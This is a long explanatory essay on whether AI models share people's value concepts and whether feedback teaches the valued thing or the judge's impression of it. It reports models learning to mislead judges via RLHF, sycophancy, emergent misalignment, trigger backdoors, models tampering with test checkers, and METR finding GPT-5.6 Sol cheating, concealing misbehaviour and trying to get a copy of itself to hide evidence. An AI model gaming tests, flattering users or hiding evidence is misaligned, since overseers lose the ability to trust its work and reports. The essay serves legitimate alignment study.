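The rate is the share of wrong answers, but the researchers doubled it for classification so that guessing would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. When a model had to both define the concept and classify some examples correctly to be credited with understanding, its later answers were only modestly better.

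A model might have a consistent concept that differs from ours, or it might have no consistent concept at all. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, whether the text was an example of it. On a scale that doubles the error rate, the average inconsistency was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In another test, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the same scale. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkins, because it misses bad answers that the model approves. But the models also had to write slightly wrong answers on purpose and then catch the mistakes, which takes more than having the concept. o3-mini scored 0.66 on this test, even though it almost never contradicted itself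 about its own examples.

The study's main weakness is that it didn't test people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it, and they support this with examples of mistakes they think no person would make. This is convincing for rhyme schemes but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which many people can define and still fail to notice in a friend's complaint about her gym membership. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. Even so, the study establishes that asking a model to define "harm" is a poor test of how it will apply the word.

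### Is an olive a vehicle?

Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, compared models with people. They took objects from a classic experiment by the psychologists Rosch and Mervis and asked whether each one belonged to its own category and to the others. A model can answer "Is a car a vehicle?" from memory, since its training text probably contains the answer many times. Few people have written about whether an olive is a vehicle, so the model has to rely on whatever concept of a vehicle it has.

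For several categories, the models' answers differed from people's in surprising ways. Models classified "words" as vehicles and as clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and objects from other categories as weapons.

Some of these answers may come from a model that has the ordinary concept but is using another sense of the word, as a botanist does when calling a tomato a fruit. But a word used in another sense can still pick out the wrong variable. Rane, Lake and Griffiths show that mismatches like these lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks, with implications for AI safety. The mistakes about weapons have more obvious consequences. If a household robot with too broad a concept of a weapon were told to lock all the weapons away, it might also lock up the garden tools.

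### Robins, penguins and compression

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a slap a less serious harm than a murder. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested whether models' internal representations preserve such differences. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, and more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

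The researchers first had a program sort each model's embeddings of the items into as many groups as people use. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score across models was about 0.45 for embeddings from the input layer and about 0.55 for those from the best layer. They then checked whether typical items were closer to the name of their category, such as whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2, though BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 0.38. Roughly, the embeddings captured which things are birds but little about which birds people consider typical.

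Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in how models and people compress information. They score a way of grouping items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \, D,$$

where a lower score is more efficient. $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. For eight birds in a single group, this is zero. For two groups of four, it is $\log_2 8 - \log_2 4 = 1$ bit, and for eight groups of one, it is 3 bits. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts. Larger groups save bits but put penguins in with robins, which increases the distance.

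The models' groups scored lower than the human categories for every number of groups tested. The researchers conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are inefficient by this measure but useful for reasoning and for dealing with new situations. However, the comparison favours the models' groups, because the sorting program forms them by making those distances small, and human categories didn't develop for that purpose. Efficiency by this measure also had no clear connection with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

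The weak match on typicality may also depend on where researchers look inside a model. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025) reports that models' representations generally match people's, and that the match is much clearer in neurons specialised for a concept than in embeddings of single words. The match appeared early in training and did not improve beyond a certain model size. Hu, Niu and Varma point out in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) that context changes how a model represents a concept. The embedding of "harm" on its own may therefore differ from the variable a model uses when it compares two plans.

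Tests of models' behavior, as well as of their internal variables, have found gaps between models' concepts and people's. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* used 187 Italian words for concrete things, such as bears, and the narrower kinds within each, such as grizzly bears. Models had to produce examples, identify categories and judge how typical examples were. Their agreement with people was low, though it varied between subject areas.

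### Signs that models and people converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that different neural networks represent the world more similarly as they improve. Natural latents would give one reason to expect this. If the hypothesis holds and extends to human brains, an AI's variables should become easier to match with ours as it learns more.

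Some studies have found that models' concepts resemble people's. Ogg et al. (2024) had people and models rate how similar pairs of objects are. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.46 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* found that larger models trained to follow instructions divide up colours more like English speakers do. When models repeatedly learned invented colour vocabularies from one another's output, they reorganised the vocabularies over time, as people do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal representations reflect people's judgements of how plausible an event is.

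These results are good evidence that at least some of a model's concepts resemble people's. They are weaker evidence about the concepts that people's values depend on, because naming a colour doesn't require weighing one person's interests against another's. The hypothesis is also mainly about networks converging with one another. Two models trained on much the same text could share a concept that no person has, and there is some evidence of this for moral concepts.

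### Harm, goodness and fairness

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined 23 open-weight models using people's judgements of everyday actions, sorted into five pairs of opposites such as care and harm. For each concept, they averaged the model's internal activity over its clearest examples. They then measured the similarity of the two averages in each pair, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

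| Pair | Average similarity | Models in which the two overlap (similarity above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

The models mostly agree with one another, including on care and harm, where their grouping looks least like people's. But this measure probably reflects subject matter as well as moral judgement. A model may represent visiting a sick sister and hitting a sister similarly because both involve a sister, even if it can easily distinguish kindness from cruelty.

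Li and colleagues also tested whether worse harms were closer to the average for harm, and likewise for the other nine concepts. At each model's best layer, the correlation with people's judgements averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. But the human scores are rough. Each is one annotator's judgement multiplied by an agreement score, so an action judged half as bad as possible, with agreement of three out of four, gets $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. A second annotator would have given somewhat different scores. Without knowing how different, we can't tell how far 0.37 is below the correlation between two annotators.

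Their training experiment bears more directly on feedback. They turned the same judgements into preferred and rejected answers and trained four models on them with DPO. The models' accuracy in judging new actions rose to between 69% and 78%, but the correspondence between their internal groupings and people's barely moved from 0.05 or 0.06. Training that acted directly on the internal groupings raised the correspondence to between 0.24 and 0.28 but changed the answers much less. A model can therefore learn to give people's verdicts on harm while its internal grouping of harms barely changes.

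In a model, a word can also pick out a mixture of two things that people keep separate. For *Value Entanglement* (2026), Cho, Li and Leshinskaya wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Three open models closely matched people's moral ratings, with correlations of 0.91, 0.97 and 0.98, but their grammar ratings also correlated with the morality of the action, at about 0.4. On a scale from −10 to 10, one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77. It rated the grammar of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29.

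The closed models didn't show the effect on grammar, but some of them had the same tendency to confuse price with morality. When GPT-5.4 nano estimated the value of a watch or clock mentioned in passing, its estimates correlated at 0.60 with the real prices and at 0.46 with the morality of the action in the sentence. Suppressing the internal direction that represents moral value removed the confusion, which suggests that this direction caused it.

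This is good evidence for the language view when it comes to the word "moral", but related words are a problem. An employer who asked such a model for the best-written application might get the one from the nicest applicant, and she would have little reason to suspect the mistake.

Agreement is much lower for fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing treasure among four pirates. In one question, a pirate must judge whether her share is acceptable. The whole treasure is worth $236 to her, and her share is worth $73. A quarter of the total would be only $59, but she can't see how the others split the rest.

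The models' answers matched those of individual people between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, had the highest rate at 67%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, matched 61% of the time. No model could have reached 100%, because people disagree. If three in four people accept a share, for example, a model's answer can match at most 75% of them. But the models matched even the most common human answer to each question only 60% to 82% of the time.

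Models agreed with people most when the pirate got a very large or very small share, which is also where people agreed most with one another, and considerably less in between. Models were stricter than people and put more weight on whether anyone would prefer somebody else's share. People sometimes accepted a swap that left them worse off but helped another pirate, and the models essentially never did. This last difference may reflect generosity rather than the concept of fairness, since the questions ask what a pirate would accept for herself. Training two of the models on people's answers mostly taught them to give the most common answer.

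None of these three studies tests happiness or wellbeing, and there is still little research of this kind on value words.

### Why a high average can mislead

Suppose a person's ratings of possible plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two AIs rate plans by their own versions of her concept, and each carries out the plan it rates highest.

- The blurred AI is slightly wrong about every plan. Its errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
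- The patchy AI agrees with her exactly on 99% of plans. The remaining 1% are plans that she would rate at −1 and the AI rates at 4.

Both AIs' ratings correlate with hers at about 0.89, so a test that reports only the correlation can't distinguish them. The table shows how she would rate, on average, the plan each AI chooses.

| Plans to choose from | An AI with exactly her concept | Blurred AI | Patchy AI |
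|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | −0.8 |

With ten plans to choose from, it hardly matters which AI she has. With a thousand, the blurred AI still does nearly as well as one that shares her concept. The patchy AI does worse than picking a plan at random because, as with the hidden killings, a set that large almost certainly includes a plan it overrates. The danger of an imperfect match therefore depends on how large the largest mistakes are and whether the AI can choose the plans that cause them.

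Random testing is bad at finding rare mistakes. If an AI misjudges one plan in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random plans will miss the problem about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake, researchers would need to test about 30,000 plans.

The pirate and olive examples suggest that real mismatches are somewhat patchy, since agreement depends heavily on the case. People disagree about a middling share of treasure, so at least some will agree with an AI that has an unusual view of it. It is more worrying when an AI calls something a weapon and no person would. Neither study shows how large the mistakes would become if an AI searched for plans that exploit them.

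### People's concepts differ too

Defenders of the language view can reply that people don't share exactly the same concepts either, so requiring an AI to match everyone's concepts exactly would set a standard that no person meets. Flatmates, for example, can live together while disagreeing about what counts as a clean kitchen. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tests how people and models associate words with colours. People failed 11% of the time for food and 20% for popular culture. For plants, one family of models failed 3% of the time, compared with 13% for people.

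This is a good reason to compare how much models differ from people with how much people differ from each other, instead of with a perfect score, and it weakens any study that lacks that comparison. This standard also suits everyday use. Someone who asks a model for a fair way to split a restaurant bill will rarely be harmed if its concept of fairness is slightly stricter than her own, and she can object if she doesn't like the result.

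People can cooperate partly because they seldom search hard for the places where their concepts differ. Tax advisers do search for them in the word "income", and the tax system keeps working only because of courts and regular changes in the law. People's misunderstandings are also fairly predictable, according to Mancoridis and colleagues, so we know roughly what to check. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

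Differences between people's concepts are also a safeguard. If a thousand officials have slightly different ideas of harm, at least one will probably object to a bad plan, whereas a thousand copies of one model are likely to all approve it. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found that alignment training reduces the conceptual diversity of language models, so asking the same model many times is a poor substitute for asking many people.

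### A test that searches for disagreement

An experiment could decide much of this by looking for the cases where concepts differ instead of sampling ordinary ones:

1. A model rates plans by a value word, such as "harmless".
2. A search program picks the plan with the highest rating from 10 candidates, then from 1,000, then from 100,000, and does this many times.
3. People learn everything relevant about the chosen plans, including anything the plans would have hidden, and rate them independently.
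4. Researchers compare the gap between the model's ratings and people's with the gap between one person's ratings and another's.

If the first gap stays about as small as the second no matter how many candidates the program searches, then the model's concept is as good as another person's for practical purposes. If the first gap keeps growing while people still agree among themselves, the critics are right about that word, regardless of the average agreement on ordinary cases. The answer could well differ between "weapon", "fair" and "happy", so researchers would have to repeat the test for each word.

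Rane, Lake and Griffiths come closest to this test. They chose unusual cases and asked people about the same ones, but they found those cases by mixing up categories, not by searching for high ratings. The test also works only for plans that people can judge once they know the facts. If a plan depended on concepts nobody has yet, there would be no human ratings to compare with the model's.

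## Whether feedback teaches the valued thing or the judge's impression of it

A model can have the same concept of accuracy as the people who train it and still learn to produce something other than accurate summaries. If raters reward summaries they believe are accurate, the model could learn to write accurate summaries or ones the raters will believe are accurate, just as ARC's reporter could turn out to be a translator or a simulator. ARC's vault was a thought experiment, but there is now some evidence from real judges, and some that the wording of a training prompt changes what a model learns.

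### Readers who became easier to fool

Training against a reward model is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether it makes answers better or only more convincing. They distinguished three ways to score an output:

- $R^*$ is whether the output is really correct, according to careful people with no time limit or a full set of tests.
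- $R^{\text{human}}$ is what one person with limited time concludes.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score that training raises, which imitates the person's conclusion.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's assessments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs. People in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so $R^{\text{train}}$ rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem.

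The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
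| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and in the first, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The judges tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote.

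When Wen and colleagues trained on $R^*$ instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This is the most relevant comparison for the pointers problem because it suggests that the trouble came from the difference between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^*$, not from the training method.

### A judge without the story

Later work has cast doubt on the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that neither the reward model nor the model in training had the information it needed. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only the start of the story, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of these excerpts as insufficient to answer the question. When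 they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both sides the whole story, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the model no longer got worse as its reward rose.

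Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the story in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that a real person with limited time can't check every answer against a long text, so they had deliberately simulated a judge who couldn't. The critics answered that the original paper never mentioned this.

The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people. But it covers only one of the study's three settings, and the critics didn't repeat the tests with human judges. They also accept that optimising for people's approval gives a model an incentive to mislead them.

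The important case for the pointers problem is an AI that knows more than its judge. The question-answering experiments didn't test this, because the model and the judge either both had the full story or both lacked it. Giving the story only to the model would show whether it uses what it knows to answer correctly or to argue better. The programming task is closer to this case, since the model can read the problem while its judge checks the program with two easy tests. But the experiment's code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, so some programs may have been wrong because the model hadn't seen the whole problem.

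### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check.

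The judges here were the users who rated replies, and a reply could please them without doing them any good. An earlier announcement, quoted on OpenAI's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Before the release, a small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. Automatic tests looked good too, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

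The testers' comments were feedback in ordinary language, and they reflected something that the scores did not. But they were too vague to identify the fault and were never used in training. Before restoring the old model, OpenAI also used ordinary language to limit the damage by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The company says this quickly removed much of the harm.

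This is good evidence that a signal based on approval can make a deployed model worse while its users seem satisfied. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. It is hard to measure because agreement is appropriate when the user is right. *SyPS* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if it accepts the user's view uncritically instead of assessing it independently. For open-ended questions, a judge based on GPT-4 decides which responses are sycophantic, so the measurement itself relies on a judge's impression. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses eight questions validated with human raters, then applies them to 838 conversations using language models.

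*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) puts the same content to a model under opposite kinds of pressure, which removes the need to know who is right. Suppose a model calls a tenancy contract fair in 80% of its answers when the user is sure it is fair, but in only 30% when the user is sure it isn't. The contract is the same, so the 50-point difference must come from the user's attitude.

In tests of six models, sycophancy increased with how firmly the user was committed to a view. Telling a model not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately and could backfire. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the model still responded to real evidence.

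*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews recent benchmarks, such as *ELEPHANT*, that measure how much models flatter a user's self-image or how quickly they give way under repeated pressure. It also cites a study in which Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. The comparison with people is useful because people flatter one another too.

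These measurements show that models defer to users, but not that feedback taught them to. Models could also have learned to defer from pretraining text, which contains plenty of flattery. GPT-4o is better evidence about the cause, because its behaviour changed after a known change in its training.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In Wen's experiments and the GPT-4o update, feedback reached the model as a score. In October 2025, two groups independently showed that adding a sentence to the training prompts can change what a model learns, even when the answers it learns from stay the same. Both groups called the technique inoculation prompting.

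Ordinary fine-tuning on an example answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction $c$ that tells the model to produce the flaw that the example answers contain, and raises $\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$ instead. Developers then use the model without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with arithmetic questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally picks up both habits when trained on these examples. When each training prompt also included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

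They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits. Suppose the model has to choose between starting its answer in Spanish or in English. If it gives Spanish a probability of $p$ and the example is in Spanish, a step of gradient descent pushes its preference towards Spanish in proportion to $1 - p$. Without the instruction, $p$ might be 0.01, so $1 - p$ is 0.99. If the instruction raises $p$ to 0.99, $1 - p$ falls to 0.01 and the push is 99 times weaker. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns those.

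The same method works on a more serious problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it hostile to people in general. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. When they removed the sentence after training, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions. They think the model had been treating the bad code as evidence of malice, and that the added sentence accounted for that malice.

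This supports the view that language helps select which concept an update attaches to. The examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", much as Demski's labels fitted both bridges and what people had labelled as bridges. The answers alone don't determine which concept a model will learn, but one sentence in the prompt had a large effect. The meaning of the sentence mattered too. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, while a very similar one that didn't mention errors had no effect.

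In another experiment, the model learned to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared in the user's message. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented this, even though it didn't name the trigger or identify the affected examples. So developers may not need to know exactly what is wrong with their data.

The sentence works through associations the model already has. After Tan and colleagues taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. They also taught it that Alice writes in capitals, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and they couldn't explain why. Critics of the language view would expect this, since the effect of the words depended on what the model had connected with each name.

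### From cheating programs to rude replies

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four kinds of flawed training data.

| Answers in the training data | What the added instruction told the model | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the visible test by cheating | To write code that works only on that test | More correct programs and less cheating than after ordinary fine-tuning |
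| Ratings of restaurant reviews, always high if the review mentions ambiance | That reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings | Much better accuracy on reviews with the opposite pattern |
| Replies that praise and agree with a user whose arithmetic is always right | To behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, with a small loss of skill |
| Persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts | To write a mean reply | Less abuse, and slightly more persuasive replies |

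In the first case, every program in the training data cheated, but with two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. It apparently learned how to write code from the cheating programs without learning to cheat.

Both groups fine-tuned models on fixed examples. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the model learns from its own answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes such a test with two small models, which could pass by tampering with the code that checked their solutions. When the prompt included a hint about this loophole, the models exploited it almost 100% of the time during training. Once the researchers removed the hint, the cheating almost disappeared.

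Larger models show the same problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that models became seriously misaligned after learning to cheat in the company's own reinforcement learning environments. He lists inoculation prompting among the ways to reduce the misalignment.

Hubinger also describes an experiment in which text helped to select a model's whole character. Anthropic's researchers trained the model on invented documents about an AI that panders to reward models. They then trained it to show some of the traits in the documents, and it developed the others as well. Hubinger suggests describing good traits in the same way and training the ones that are easiest to check, in the hope that the rest will follow. If this works, language would be a practical way to point a model at values that people can't easily score.

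### Why influence isn't precision

In these experiments, the wording of instructions influenced what the model learned, but the effects were much less precise than the instructions. In the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise people less but did little to reduce its agreement with wrong answers. The model could therefore separate praise from agreement when the instruction named one of them, yet it reacted very differently to two sentences that most people would consider equivalent.

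Wichers and colleagues found that instructions tend to work better the more they bring out the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for both the arithmetic and one of the programming models. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$), so developers would still have to find a good instruction by trial and error. For another programming model the method failed completely, because none of the instructions made it cheat before training.

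The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked. Unwanted behaviour can also return without such a request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against malice were still misaligned under some harmless system prompts. The instruction may have partly tied the malice to certain contexts instead of keeping it out of the model.

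More basically, an inoculating sentence describes what training should leave out rather than what people value. This is enough when the data teach useful skills apart from one fault that the developers can describe, such as cheating on tests. But when the fault is a judge's mistaken belief, developers who could describe it accurately could often correct the feedback instead.

### Eleven hours or 270

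Even very capable models sometimes succeed at a task without doing what people meant. In June 2026, the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. For this model, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating:

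| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's own safety document for the model also acknowledges cheating.

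The highest estimate is more than twenty times the usual one, so it matters a great deal whether "complete the task" means passing the tests or solving the problem. But the figures don't show why the model cheated, and there are at least three possible explanations:

- It misread the words. The instructions may not have made clear which strategies were off limits, and METR says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.
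- It understood what people wanted but had little motivation to do it.
- Its training had rewarded passing tests by any available means, so it had learned to take shortcuts.

The last two explanations can both be true, since such rewards could have caused the weak motivation. There is some evidence against misreading. METR says the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A model that hides what it did has probably predicted that somebody would object. However, those incidents may not have the same cause as the cheating in METR's tasks.

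METR was mainly measuring capability and wasn't trying to separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers could ask the model beforehand whether a shortcut is allowed. If it answers no and then takes the shortcut, it hasn't misunderstood the rule. To measure how much the rewards contributed, they could train one copy of the model on tasks with loopholes and another on the same tasks without them, then compare how often each cheats on new tasks.

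### A judge who never reads the last page

None of this research tests natural-language feedback from a judge whose mistakes the researchers know in advance. Wen's judges made mistakes but gave no reasons. The inoculation experiments used words, but to describe a fault in the data rather than to give a mistaken opinion. An experiment in which judges with known mistakes gave feedback in words would show whether a model learns the concept a judge names or learns to repeat her mistakes.

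Suppose a model summarises loan offers, and a judge comments on whether each summary is accurate. She is careful, except that she never reads the last page, where some lenders put an extra charge. If a summary claims that there are no extra charges, she writes, "Accurate, and clear about the costs", even when the last page lists one. The researchers have read every page, so they know exactly when she is wrong. The experiment could then run as follows:

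1. The researchers check that the model can find a charge on the last page before training, and that it agrees a summary denying the charge is inaccurate. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem with the shortened stories, in which the model had no way to be right.
2. They train several copies of the model by self-distillation, in which the model learns to write as it would have written with the feedback in front of it. One copy receives the judge's comments. Another receives only a bare "good" or "bad", and a third receives the comments with "accurate" changed to "convincing".
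3. They vary how often the judge is wrong in the training data, from never to 1% to 10%.
4. They test every copy on new offers with a charge on the last page and count how many summaries deny or omit it.

The second copy shows what the judge's words add to her verdict, and the third shows whether the word "accurate" matters. With 500 test offers, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two copies would be clear.

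If the word used in the feedback determines which concept the model learns, the first copy should report the charges clearly more reliably than the other two, even after training on comments that ignored them. If the copies trained on "accurate" and "convincing" leave out the charge equally often, the model has learned what satisfies the judge, regardless of the word she uses. The results could also depend on the number of mistakes. The idealised learner that needed 808 extra bits to keep accuracy as its target would drop that target after enough mistakes, and a real model might do the same even if the word had guided it at first.

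Part of this has already been tried. The restaurant experiment used training data with a known flaw and test data that reversed it, so the researchers could see which rule the model had learned. But their added sentence described the flaw correctly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer to the case of a weak judge. It proposes labelling each training prompt with the kind of evaluation the answer will get, so that a model trained on weak feedback can later behave as if a stronger evaluator were checking it. Its two experiments were deliberately small.

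The loan experiment could include such labels. A fourth copy would be trained on prompts that say "The assessor doesn't read the last page" and tested on prompts that say the assessor reads everything. A fifth would get only a vague warning that the assessor may have missed something. The fifth copy is the more important test, because developers often won't know what their judges miss. The result with the unusual token gives some reason to hope a vague warning would work.

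The experiment depends on the researchers knowing more than the judge. Hubinger thinks people can still check current models' work by reading it, and that the hard problem begins when they no longer can. A page the judge skips is only a partial substitute for something nobody understands. The model has read many warnings about the small print in loan agreements, so it may learn to allow for a judge who ignores it, but it would have read no warnings about a mistake nobody has noticed.
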